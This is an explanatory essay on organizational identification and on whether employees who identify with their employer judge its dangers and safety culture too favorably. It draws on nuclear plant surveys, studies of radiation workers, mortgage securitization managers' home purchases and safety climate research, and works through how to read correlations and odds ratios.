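# Organizational identification and how employees judge their own employer's risks and misconduct

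## What does it mean to identify with an employer, and how is it measured?

Organizational identification is the degree to which people define themselves by their membership of the organization they work for. Management researchers study it mostly because employers like its effects: people who identify strongly with a company tend to work harder for it and to stay. It also matters to regulators, journalists and customers, who rarely see the inside of a chemical plant or an AI laboratory and so rely on the people who work there to say how dangerous the work is and how honestly the managers describe it. Those people draw salaries from the company, some own its stock, and many regard it as part of who they are. If identifying with the company makes them judge it more favorably, outsiders are getting a rosier picture than they think, even from employees who are sincere.

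### Oneness with a company

Scholars had written about workers merging with their organizations since at least the 1930s, but the modern research starts with *Social identity theory and the organization* (Ashforth and Mael, 1989), which described identification as a perception of oneness with a group. *Organizational Images and Member Identification* (Dutton, Dukerich and Harquail, 1994) defined it more exactly, as the degree to which people define themselves by the same attributes they believe define the organization. For example, an engineer who thinks her firm is unusually honest, and that she is honest in the same way, identifies strongly with it if being a member also matters more to her sense of self than her other memberships do.

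Employees can identify with an employer without being proud of it. Dutton and colleagues describe the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey when homeless people were sheltering in its bus terminal and the press was calling the agency inhumane. One employee told of a colleague who ran the Lincoln Tunnel, a job far removed from homelessness, and still had to answer for the terminal at a neighborhood cookout. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, angry customers sent oil-soaked, cut-up credit cards to the staff of Exxon's card center, who had no part in the spill. Outsiders judged these employees by their employer, and those who identified with it took the judgment personally.

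Research on organizational identification draws on social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. People get part of their sense of self from the groups they belong to. They like to think well of themselves, so they look for a favorable view of those groups, largely by comparing them with other groups. They can change which groups and traits they compare. *Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, 2008) cites a study in which psychology students saw intelligence as typical of their group when they compared themselves with art students, but creativity when they compared themselves with physics students. Similarly, an employee could see their employer as safe by comparing it with a careless competitor.

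The theory allows for employees to react against their company's misconduct as well as to overlook it. Ploeger and Bisel (2013), in *The Role of Identification in Giving Sense to Unethical Organizational Behavior*, argue that strongly identified employees have good reason not to notice that their company is unethical, because admitting it comes close to admitting the same about themselves. Ploeger and Bisel also describe the opposite reaction. An employee who sees a gap between the company's values and his or her own may pull away from the company (disidentification) or try to close the gap from inside.

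Besides esteem, Ashforth and colleagues say people are motivated by the wish to belong, to reduce uncertainty and to remain the same person over time. People at work also identify with their team and their profession. Looking back after 35 years in *Back to the Future* (2024), Ashforth and Mael wrote that they would now put less emphasis on social identity theory and the organization, and more on emotion and these other attachments, which often matter more than the organization does.

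### Six statements

Researchers usually measure identification with a six-statement questionnaire from Mael and Ashforth (1992), in *Alumni and their alma mater*. They tried it on 297 graduates of an all-male religious college, not on employees. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement, typically on a five-point scale, and a higher average means stronger identification. A version worded for companies appears in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Cheating Behavior*. One statement is "When someone criticizes my company, it feels like a personal insult", and another is about usually saying "we" rather than "they" when talking about the company.

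People who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest. Psychologists measure this consistency with a reliability coefficient, which approaches 1 as the answers become more consistent. *A study of the effects of job insecurity on organizational citizenship behavior* reports a coefficient of 0.87 for the original college sample. Landabur, Escobar-Campusano and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale*, also found 0.87 when they replaced the college with "my country" and gave the statements to 523 Chileans.

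Reliability shows that the six statements measure one thing, but it doesn't show what that thing is. *Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility and Workplace Pro-Environmental Behaviors* reproduces another of the statements, which is about feeling embarrassed if the media criticized the organization. A person can feel embarrassed because the story is unfair or because it is true. So a high score is evidence of a strong tie to the organization, but not by itself evidence that the respondent thinks the company is innocent.

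### What identification is not

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, has spent nineteen years at a chemical company. She says "we" when she talks about it at dinner, and a hostile newspaper article about it ruins her morning. She would score near the top of Mael and Ashforth's identification scale. But she also dislikes her job, thinks the new owners' goals are foolish and is applying for work elsewhere, so she would score low on job satisfaction and organizational commitment. Commitment means attachment to an organization and acceptance of its goals, which a person can have without making the organization part of their identity.

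Ruth is unusual, since people who score high on one of these measures generally score high on the others. But the measures don't all capture the same thing. Van Knippenberg and Sleebos (2006), in *Organizational identification versus organizational commitment*, surveyed 133 university faculty. Among people with similar levels of identification, commitment was still related to job satisfaction and to intentions to stay or leave. When they held commitment constant instead, identification was still related to how far people defined themselves by their membership. They concluded that commitment is a relationship between an employee and a separate organization, whereas identification is a sense of being one with it. Some evidence also suggests that identification comes first. Stinglhamber, Marique and colleagues (2015), in *Employees’ Organizational Identification and Affective Organizational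 Commitment*, surveyed staff of a Belgian federal service twice, and 695 people answered both times. Identification in the first survey predicted how commitment changed by the second.

Confusing identification with fear of retaliation does more damage. Ruth is about to leave, so she is afraid of nobody. If she says the storage tanks are safe, she believes it. A frightened colleague may say the same thing while thinking the tanks are dangerous. An anonymous survey would reveal the colleague's real opinion but wouldn't change Ruth's answer. Confidential hotlines and whistleblower protections also reduce fear, but they don't correct a sincere belief that is too favorable.

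### Judging, speaking and acting

Suppose Ruth's managers have postponed the inspection of one of those tanks. She can judge the risk that the tank will leak, and events may prove her wrong. She can also judge whether the managers did wrong, since the postponement could be wrong even if the tank holds for another thirty years. In making this second judgment, she might engage in moral disengagement, which means thinking in ways that make a harmful act seem acceptable. Whatever she concludes, she still has to decide whether to speak, to whom, and what to do if somebody asks her to sign a false inspection record.

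Writers on identification often fail to separate these outcomes. Ploeger and Bisel cite an argument by Dukerich, Kramer and McLean Parks that highly identified members may commit unethical acts, turn a blind eye to them or help cover them up. That argument combines acting, judging and speaking, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. They may even move in opposite directions. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), combined 40 studies and found that employees who identify more also speak up more. So Ruth might think too well of the company and still speak up the most in meetings. But speaking up in that research includes offering ideas for improving the company, which is very different from calling an inspector about a tank.

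### How big is a correlation of 0.2?

Much of the evidence on these outcomes consists of correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and describe how closely two scores move together, with 0 meaning no tendency either way. Suppose identification and a favorable view of the company's safety correlate at 0.2, and both scores follow a bell curve. About 56 in 100 people in the more identified half of the staff will then view the company's safety more favorably than the typical employee does, compared with about 44 in 100 in the less identified half. The two groups differ, but knowing which half an employee belongs to is a poor guide to that employee's view.

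Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance (how widely answers spread around their average) in one measure that the other can predict. With a correlation of 0.2, employees' identification scores would predict 4 percent of the variance in their views of safety. This does not show that identification causes those views.

*Where there is light, there is dark* (Conroy, Henle and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found average correlations of 0.41 between identification and desirable work attitudes and 0.29 between identification and desirable behavior. Identification therefore accounts for about 17 percent of the variance in those attitudes and 8 percent in that behavior. *How an Employer-Employee Identity Discrepancy May be Exhausting Your People*, ScienceForWork's summary of a 2021 evidence review, reports a stronger correlation with job satisfaction, about 0.54.

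When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether someone reported a problem, researchers often give an odds ratio. If 20 of every 100 weakly identified employees report a problem, their odds of reporting are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of every 100 strongly identified employees do, their odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Dividing 0.11 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 0.44, where 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio is easy to misread as the ratio of the two groups' chances of reporting, which in this example is 0.5. An odds ratio of 2 raises a chance of 1 percent to about 2 percent, but a chance of 50 percent only to 67 percent.

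### Five ways to get the same correlation

Suppose a survey shows that employees who identify more strongly with their company also think it safer and more honest. Outsiders will worry that identification has biased the employees' judgment through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favor the conclusion one wants. Dutton and colleagues describe a loop of this kind in a theoretical model, but they did not test it. In the model, the more people define themselves by the virtues they believe the company has, the more attractive it looks to them, which strengthens their identification.

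Employees' favorable view of their employer may also be a cause of identification rather than a result of it. Weisman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Antecedents of Organizational Identification*, reviewed 394 articles and found that employees identify more with organizations that they believe have integrity and act responsibly. A disaster can make them reconsider. In one of the reviewed studies, identification rose with the company's perceived social responsibility but not with its perceived financial performance. If this fully explains the link, the favorable view came before the attachment and may be well deserved. But these studies measure conduct as employees perceive it, so skillful publicity could produce the same result as good behavior.

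Selection also plays a part, since people who think well of an employer join and stay, while critics stay away or leave. Dutton and colleagues give the example of a vegetarian journalist, who will be drawn to *Vegetarian Times* sooner than to a bow-hunting magazine. They also cite a study in which accounting recruits whose values fitted the firm's were more satisfied a year later and more inclined to stay. Stinglhamber and colleagues found that identification is linked to lower turnover through commitment. A survey of current staff misses everyone who thought badly of the employer and quit, so its results can be favorable even if nobody's opinion has changed. Selection can also hide a bias, because if only devoted employees remain, their identification scores cluster at the top and vary too little for a correlation to show clearly.

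The employees may also be right. Insiders have information that outsiders lack, and Dutton and colleagues expect strongly identified members to seek more contact with the organization, so they may know its safeguards best. But Dutton and colleagues also point out that insiders bring different values and goals to the information they have. In their example, top managers at Dow Corning Wright, a maker of breast implants, seemed unaware of how badly the controversy over the implants had hurt the firm's reputation. This example concerns public opinion rather than the implants themselves, but it shows that even senior insiders can misjudge their firm's situation.

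Identification may correlate with praise for the company because the same questionnaire measured both. Someone who is in a good mood, or who tends to agree with survey statements, will score high on both. Researchers call this common method variance. In the meta-analysis of speaking up, both this and the choice of identification scale made a significant difference to the size of the correlation. Overlapping content can also inflate correlations. One of the six statements in Mael and Ashforth's scale is about taking criticism of the company as an insult, so a study that correlates the scale with defensiveness under criticism is partly measuring the same thing twice.

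Better designs can rule out some of these explanations. Surveying the same people twice, as Stinglhamber and colleagues did, shows what came first. Checking employees' opinions against accident records or inspections can show whether a favorable view was mistaken. Experiments can provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect, because researchers choose at random who is reminded of their membership. But laboratory studies typically create a temporary sense of belonging, which Ashforth and colleagues say disappears as soon as the experiment ends. They contrast it with a deeper kind, in which the organization has become a lasting part of how a person sees themselves. Ruth has this deeper kind after nineteen years at a chemical company, and researchers can't assign that experience at random.

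## Do employees who identify with their employer see less danger in its work?

Ruth, the engineer with nineteen years at one chemical company, thinks its storage tanks are safe. To find out whether her attachment to the company affects that opinion, researchers would have to measure how strongly she and her colleagues identify with it, ask each of them how likely a leak is, and compare the answers with an independent estimate. Researchers have rarely done all three in one study. The closest are two papers from the 1990s about a nuclear power plant, which measured organizational commitment instead of identification.

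### 428 workers at a nuclear plant

For *Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*, Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993) surveyed 428 employees of a nuclear power plant, reusing questions from earlier surveys of the public and of industrial workers so that they could compare the answers. The employees thought nuclear plants were safer, and a serious nuclear accident less likely, than the public did. They did not consider hazards at work much of a problem, and they rated their overall risks at work no higher than employees of other industrial companies rated theirs. Within the plant, employees who thought a serious accident more likely were less committed to the organization.

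Kivimäki and Kalimo call this last correlation significant, which means only that chance alone would rarely produce it. With 428 people, a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, is large enough to be significant, so the link could be real and still account for only 1 percent of the variance.

All 428 people worked at the same plant, so the correlation can't be explained by more committed employees working at safer plants. Employees who gave different estimates of the probability of a serious accident there can't all have been right, but the correlation doesn't show who was wrong. The committed employees may have underestimated the danger, or their less committed colleagues may have overestimated it. The committed employees may also have had better information, for instance because they had worked there longer or closer to the reactor.

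Kivimäki, Kalimo and Salminen (1995), in *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management*, also examined employees' opinions of management. Perceived nuclear risk and commitment were each most closely related to employees' opinions of top management. Those who trusted top managers and were satisfied with them thought the plant safer and accepted the organization's goals and values more. Like the earlier paper, this one covers 428 nuclear plant workers, and the two papers share two authors, so they appear to use the same sample and should count as one piece of evidence.

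Trust in management could produce the whole link between commitment and perceived risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that trust correlates with commitment at 0.5 and with perceived risk at −0.4, and that nothing else connects commitment with perceived risk. The two will then correlate at −0.2 (0.5 times −0.4), a realistic size, although neither affects the other.

Some workers may have seen managers shut down a reactor over a minor fault, which gives them good reason both to trust those managers and to expect no accident. But attachment may also bias judgment through trust. An employee who identifies with the company may give its managers the benefit of the doubt and so believe them when they say the plant is safe. Adjusting for trust would remove a misleading correlation in the first case and a real effect of attachment in the second. Kivimäki and colleagues surveyed the workers only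 once, so their results fit both explanations.

The link with trust also appears outside nuclear power, and for supervisors as well as top managers. In *Dimensions of interpersonal relationships and safety in the steel industry*, Watson, Scott and colleagues surveyed 395 employees of a large steel company and found that those who trusted their supervisor more also thought their work environment was safer. Employees' shared norms also predicted how safe they thought it was. These results don't show whether the environment was actually safe.

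### Do nuclear workers simply know more than the public?

Nuclear workers may think an accident is unlikely because they understand reactors. If so, they differ from the public because the public knows less about reactors, and loyalty to their employer has nothing to do with it.

Their opinions of other kinds of radiation give some support to this. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012), most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but medical X-rays and radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas, as more risky. *Radiation risk perception* (2014) compared 1,020 members of the public with 332 experts regularly exposed to radiation, and also found that the experts saw less risk in nuclear waste and nuclear accidents, and more in X-rays and natural radiation. People who had merely grown used to radiation,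 or who wanted to defend it in general, would have rated all of these lower.

But the reversal also suits people who want to think well of their industry. Medical X-rays and natural radiation don't come from the nuclear industry, so a nuclear worker who finds both worrying can regard the plant as a minor source of radiation by comparison. Social identity theory predicts such comparisons. Experts might see more risk in X-rays because they know more, because the comparison flatters their industry, or both.

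New employees help separate these explanations because they have had less time to become attached to an employer. Perko, Adam and Stassen (2015), in *The differences in perception of radiological risks*, compared new and experienced workers in the Belgian nuclear sector with members of the public. Both groups of workers thought medical X-rays riskier than an accident at a nuclear installation. Members of the public without experience of radiation thought the opposite, and those with experience rated the two risks about the same. The new employees already ranked the risks as their experienced colleagues did, so years of service can't be the whole explanation. They may have studied radiation before they were hired, or there may be a selection effect, in which people who fear nuclear accidents don't apply for jobs in the industry.

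Perko and colleagues also found that people with more experience of radiation saw less risk in it. Experience can teach people how safeguards work, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters. If Ruth's tanks had a 1 percent chance of a major leak each year, she would still have had about an 83 percent chance of seeing none in nineteen years. If the annual chance were 0.1 percent, she would have had about a 98 percent chance. Nineteen years without a major leak therefore hardly help her tell which risk she faces, even though one is ten times the other. She could find those years too reassuring even if she felt no loyalty to the company.

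Working with radiation doesn't always make people less afraid of it. Orton, Sjöberg and colleagues (2001) studied industrial radiographers, who use radiation to inspect materials such as welds, in Hungary and the United Kingdom. Across a long list of risks, the radiographers' average ratings were similar to those of 1,461 British citizens, but the radiographers rated the risks from radiation considerably higher. Radiographers who knew more about radiation saw more personal risk in it in the United Kingdom but less in Hungary. Radiographers handle the radiation source themselves, and may worry about that more than plant workers worry about a reactor accident that may never happen.

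A better check is to compare employees' opinions with a calculation of the actual danger. *Risk perception and safety in the UK offshore oil and gas industry* surveyed 622 workers on six production platforms about how safe they felt from major hazards, such as explosions and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well). It then compared their answers with quantitative risk assessments, in which engineers estimate the probability and consequences of each kind of accident. The workers tended to feel less safe from the hazards that the engineers considered worse.

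This counts against the idea that industrial workers are unaware of danger. However, workers can rank the hazards correctly and still underestimate every one of them. If the true chances of three accidents were 3, 2 and 1 percent, a worker who guessed 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 percent would rank them perfectly, but each guess would be too low by a factor of ten. The engineers' figures were also estimates, not accident records. And a match for the workforce as a whole doesn't show whether the most attached workers felt safer than the rest.

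### Danger can weaken the attachment

The correlation at the nuclear plant could also arise because seeing danger makes workers less committed. A worker who finds a serious fault may decide that an accident is more likely, lose trust in the managers and feel less committed.

Ford and Tetrick (2011), in *Relations among occupational hazards, attitudes, and safety performance*, provide some evidence that danger reduces identification. They measured identification itself among 171 hospital employees in 21 occupations, and took the hazards of each occupation from O*NET, a United States government database that describes jobs. Employees in more hazardous occupations identified less with the hospital. Since the hazard ratings came from outside the survey, loyal employees couldn't have lowered them by understating the danger. Their loyalty also can't have made their occupations safer, although people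 who identify strongly might move into safer jobs. Hazardous jobs may also differ from safe ones in pay, status or prospects, any of which could affect identification, so the result doesn't prove that danger reduces it.

Employees may also become attached to a company because it looks after them. Michael, Evans and colleagues (2005), in *Management commitment to safety as organizational support*, surveyed 641 hourly workers at three wood products plants. The work is hazardous, with sawmills and planing mills having 8.9 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2001, compared with a national average of 5.7. Workers who thought management was committed to safety were more committed to the company, and their supervisors rated their work more highly. The researchers interpret this as employees repaying an employer that seems to care about them. Employees filled in the forms without managers present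 and were promised confidentiality, which makes it less likely that fear explains the favorable answers, but committed workers may still have given managers more credit than they deserved.

Employees who see little danger aren't necessarily careless. At the hospital Ford and Tetrick studied, employees who identified more strongly with their employer participated more in safety activities. Rao, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of perceived risk on nuclear power plant operators' safety behavior*, studied 349 operators at two Chinese plants and found that those who saw more risk behaved less safely. Perhaps the strain of feeling in danger made it harder to work carefully, or perhaps operators in badly run teams had good reasons both to worry and to cut corners. Rao and colleagues favor the first explanation and recommend that managers support operators who feel at risk. Under either explanation,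 a regulator can't infer that workers are complacent just from their low estimate of danger.

### What mortgage managers did with their own money

An employee can tick "very safe" on a questionnaire out of loyalty, habit or caution, and loses nothing if the answer is wrong. People are more careful when they buy a house, so Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used finance professionals' own housing decisions to infer what they believed before the American housing crash. They studied managers in mortgage securitization, who bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people suspected afterwards that these managers had kept selling even though they knew house prices were about to collapse. If the managers did know, they should have protected themselves against losses on their own homes.

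Cheng and colleagues took names from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in early 2006 and found 400 mid-level managers in public property records. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who followed companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. The analysts worked for similar financial firms and had similar careers, but had less reason to know about mortgages. The table gives the number of transactions per 100 homeowners in each year. Sales exclude homes that the owner replaced within six months.

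| Transaction and year | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
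| Sold a home, 2007 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Sold a home, 2008 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Sold a home, 2009 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

In 2005, near the top of the market, the securitization managers bought second or more expensive homes at a much higher rate than the analysts, and the difference remained after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for owning several homes. The gap was wider in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than around New York, although the Californian sample was small. The managers sold little before 2007 and then sold more than either comparison group. Cheng and colleagues trace much of that difference to managers who had lost their jobs. These published figures do not support the reading in Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013), which cites an earlier draft of the study as showing that the managers were slower to sell once prices began to fall.

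They also compared each person's home trading with how that person would have done by keeping the homes they owned in 2000 and making no further trades. By this measure, the managers did about 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Among the managers, those who issued mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those who invested in them, even though the issuers put the securities together and should have been the most likely to know if they were bad.

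Some of the managers could simply afford bigger houses. Their average income at purchase, as stated on mortgage applications, rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But people who expect their bonuses to disappear should buy cheaper homes relative to their current income, and Cheng and colleagues found no clear sign that the managers did this, since the price of a typical purchase stayed at about three times income. The managers also sold many of their boom-time purchases in 2007 and 2008, so they are less likely to have bought them to enjoy for decades regardless of prices.

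House purchases avoid several problems with the nuclear survey. The managers never filled in a questionnaire, so neither a good mood nor a tendency to agree with statements can explain the results, and they weren't buying homes to impress a regulator. Cheng and colleagues also argue that home purchases reveal beliefs better than trades in the employer's own shares, because loyalty to the company may affect those trades. Superior knowledge can't explain why the managers bought so much just before prices fell. Bad luck might, because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. In a preliminary version of the paper, however, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers, who knew the housing market but worked outside securitization, did better with their homes than the securitization managers.

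None of this shows that identification was responsible, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure how the managers felt about their employers. Optimists about housing may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business. Managers who earned their living from mortgages also had a financial reason to hope the boom would last, whether or not they cared about the firm. Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, which may have included bets against housing. The managers' own homes were also not the subprime properties (homes bought by borrowers with poor credit) behind the worst loans, so a manager might have distrusted those loans and still expected prices in a wealthy suburb to hold up.

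The study shows that people at the center of a dangerous business can fail to see a crash coming, even with better information than almost anyone outside it. Most of these managers do not seem to have secretly feared one, so an anonymous hotline would have revealed little.

### What a direct test would need

To show that strongly identified employees discount risk, researchers would need to ask for predictions they can later check. They could ask staff at several chemical plants to forecast the number of reportable leaks in the coming year, measure identification at hiring and each year after, and keep in touch with those who leave. If employees forecast too few leaks, and their forecasts became more optimistic after their identification grew, that would be good evidence of bias. If the strongly identified employees forecast accurately and their detached colleagues forecast too many leaks,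 the outsiders' worry would be misplaced.

Good evidence shows that nuclear workers consider a serious accident less likely than the public does. The evidence that more attached employees see less danger than their colleagues comes mainly from one plant and concerns commitment rather than identification. None of these studies showed that identification causes employees to underestimate danger, and this remains the least directly tested of the main claims about identification. It is still a reasonable suspicion, and the case of the mortgage managers gives reason to doubt that insiders always know best. Researchers have collected far more data on the related question of how employees rate their organization's safety practices.

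## Does identification make employees rate safety culture more favorably?

Companies in dangerous industries often ask employees how seriously the organization takes safety. In one survey of American nuclear plants, employees rated their agreement with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. Other statements concerned whether the station rewarded people for reporting safety problems and whether employees were afraid to admit their mistakes. Researchers average the answers to measure safety climate, the employees' shared perception of how much priority their organization gives to safety. Safety culture is the wider set of values and habits that affect safety. Many people call these questionnaires safety culture surveys, but they capture only what employees notice and are willing to report.

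Managers and regulators usually take a high average safety culture rating to mean that employees follow procedures and report faults early, and so have fewer accidents. The rating doesn't measure how dangerous employees think their workplace is. A nuclear worker can think a serious accident very unlikely because the reactor has good backup systems, and still think the managers care more about output than safety.

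### What averaging doesn't remove

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) report the nuclear survey in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of the three worked for the US nuclear regulator and the third for an industry-run institute. The survey team invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant, and slightly under half responded. This produced 2,876 usable questionnaires from 63 plants, or about 46 per plant.

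Averaging over 46 people cancels out many individual influences on the scores, such as a bad mood or an unusually strict supervisor. The paper's figures imply that only about 6 percent of the variance in employees' overall scores lay between plants, so two colleagues at the same plant disagreed almost as much as two employees of different plants. The averages were still reliable enough to compare plants.

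Averaging survey responses can't cancel an error that most employees share. If three quarters of the staff give their employer the benefit of the doubt, a larger survey will only measure their overly favorable opinion more precisely. An average can also hide a gap between managers' and front-line workers' ratings.

### Construction workers and air traffic workers

*Social identity, safety climate and self-reported accidents among construction workers* (2017) surveyed 478 workers building two large hospitals in Denmark. The workers answered questions about how strongly they identified with their workgroup, such as a team of carpenters, and with the construction site as a whole. They also rated the safety climate of each.

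Identification and safety climate correlated at 0.56 for the workgroup and 0.53 for the site. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of workers in the more identified half rate their workgroup's safety climate above the typical rating. The researchers' statistical model corrects for unreliable answers, which generally makes correlations larger, but the link is still strong for this kind of research.

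Some of the link between identification and safety ratings may come from workers who tend to agree with any statement. Negatively worded statements help guard against this, but the researchers dropped the ones about the workgroup because they fitted poorly with the rest. Still, a general tendency to agree wouldn't explain why identification with the workgroup correlated at 0.56 with the workgroup's safety climate but only 0.37 with the site's, or why identification with the site was more closely related to the site's safety climate than to the workgroup's. Workers seem to have rated most favorably whichever group they felt part of. But they worked for 15 different companies, and neither group was their employer, so the study is only indirect evidence about loyalty to a company.

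*Understanding safety culture and safety citizenship* (Tear, 2023) used survey data from 1,427 air traffic workers to study employees' identification with their organization. Safety citizenship means voluntary contributions to safety, such as helping a colleague work safely. In Tear's model, a good safety culture leads employees to identify more with the organization, and those who identify more then contribute more to safety. Employees' beliefs about how strongly their colleagues identified also linked safety culture to behavior, especially among employees who identified strongly themselves.

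The Danish researchers assume the opposite, that identification influences safety climate, because people who see themselves as members of a group adopt its norms and think well of its values. Identification would bias the ratings only if this assumption is correct. In Tear's account, employees become attached to an organization because they already think it takes safety seriously, and that judgment may be accurate.

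As with trust and commitment at the nuclear plant, a single survey can't show which direction is correct. Tear tested the model on held-back data, which guards against chance patterns, but a model with the direction reversed could pass the same test.

The Danish researchers suggest that managers could build a stronger safety climate by getting workers to identify with the site, for example through social events and a common canteen. These measures might prevent injuries if workers who identify with the site adopt good safety habits, but if identification only makes workers more generous on questionnaires, scores will rise without the site becoming safer.

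Workers who rated their workgroup's safety climate higher reported fewer accidents over the previous two weeks (odds ratio 0.59). But they gave both answers on the same questionnaire, and someone who thinks well of their workgroup may also be quicker to forget a slip or a fall.

### Two plants with the same score gap

Suppose Ruth's company owns a second chemical plant, with the same kinds of tanks and the same number of employees. Employees at both plants rate safety on a seven-point scale. Ruth's plant averages 5.6 and the second averages 5.2, so head office sends its safety advisers to the second plant.

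Someone at head office then divides the answers by how strongly employees identify with the company:

| | Ruth's plant | The other plant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who identify strongly | 75% | 25% |
| Their average rating | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Average rating from everyone else | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Plant average | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Ratings at the two plants differ only because more people at Ruth's plant identify strongly. One explanation is that managers at both plants treat safety exactly the same way, and strong identification adds 0.8 to the rating an employee would otherwise give. If so, the advisers are going to the other plant for no good reason.

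But a plant that deserves its score could produce the same table. Perhaps employees who have seen a manager stop production to fix a fault rate safety culture 5.8 and come to identify with the company, while those who haven't seen this rate it 5.0 and don't identify with the company. More people at Ruth's plant may have seen it because it happens more often there. Adjusting the scores for identification would then remove a real difference in safety.

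Head office could look for the answer in leak records. If the plants are equally safe, automatic sensors should detect about as many leaks at each, say 20 a year. If Ruth's plant is better run, they should detect fewer there, perhaps 12. One year of records wouldn't be enough, because two equally safe plants that average 20 leaks would differ by six or more in nearly four years out of ten by chance. Over five years, 60 leaks at one plant and 100 at the other would be hard to explain by chance.

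Employees' own leak reports would be a worse guide. Suppose both plants have 20 leaks, but Ruth's colleagues report 18 and the staff of the other plant report 10. Ruth's plant would look more dangerous because its employees are more conscientious about reporting. If her colleagues instead kept quiet to protect the plant's reputation, its record would look as good as its survey score, and both would overstate its safety. Unannounced inspections would avoid this problem if the inspectors hadn't seen the survey scores.

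### Do plants with high scores perform better?

Morrow and colleagues similarly compared each plant's average score in mid-2010 with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011, covering almost the whole American nuclear industry. The table gives the correlations for eight of these measures. A negative number means plants with higher scores had fewer problems. With 63 plants, chance alone seldom produces a correlation much stronger than 0.25 in either direction.

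| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints from plant personnel to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider problem | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events due to human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
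| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Work accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations in the full set were statistically significant, all 13 in the expected direction. Rating a plant generously doesn't prevent reactor shutdowns, so employees' ratings must contain some real information about how well their plant is run.

The survey answers may not contain much that the regulator didn't already know. Employees answering in the summer of 2010 had heard about their plant's shutdowns that year, and a plant with problems in 2010 may well have had them in 2011 too. Simple correlations don't show whether the survey added any information beyond the plant's existing record.

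The study by Morrow and colleagues gives some reason to trust a ranking of plants, but it can't rule out that nuclear workers in general think too well of their industry. The table would look the same if the staff of all 63 plants had rated their employer a full point too high. The average score was 5.61 out of 7, between "somewhat agree" and "agree", and Morrow and colleagues point out that nobody has established what score counts as healthy.

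Nearly everyone agreed strongly with the statements about their own responsibility for safety, such as whether it was their job to raise concerns. The average score was 6.54, and scores were unrelated to most measures of performance. People tend to be generous when they rate themselves. If employees who identify strongly with their company treat questions about it as partly about themselves, their answers to those questions should also be high and uninformative. Morrow and colleagues did not measure identification, so their data can't confirm this.

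### Injuries change the ratings

In other industries, researchers have mostly compared safety climate with injuries. Morrow and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found correlations of 0.22 to 0.39 in magnitude with accidents and injuries, and 0.43 to 0.61 with employees' reports of their own safety behavior. The correlations with behavior may be higher because safety climate affects behavior more directly than it affects accidents. But employees' ratings also tend to agree more closely with the same employees' other answers than with events, which would happen if some people answered every question more favorably.

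In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies that counted injuries after the safety climate survey from studies that counted them before it. Past injuries predicted a group's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted future injuries. This makes the surveys less useful as an early warning. But employees rate safety lower after colleagues get hurt, which suggests that loyalty doesn't blind them to events.

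Two problems make these correlations hard to interpret. First, some questionnaires ask how hazardous the job is as well as how managers treat safety, and Beus and colleagues found that irrelevant content of this kind inflated the correlations. Offshore drilling, for example, injures people more often than office work does, however careful the managers are. Second, injury records are incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite an American audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. The true link with safety climate is stronger than it looks if employees at badly run sites hide the most injuries, but weaker if loyal employees hide them to protect a site they also rate highly.

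In some industries, events that don't harm anyone are harder to hide. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compared survey answers from 2,188 employees of an oil and gas company with oil and gas leaks on 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks over the next 12 months, and the scores predicted leaks better than technical indicators did. These installations had also had more leaks in the 12 months before the survey, so employees may again have been reacting to problems they had already seen.

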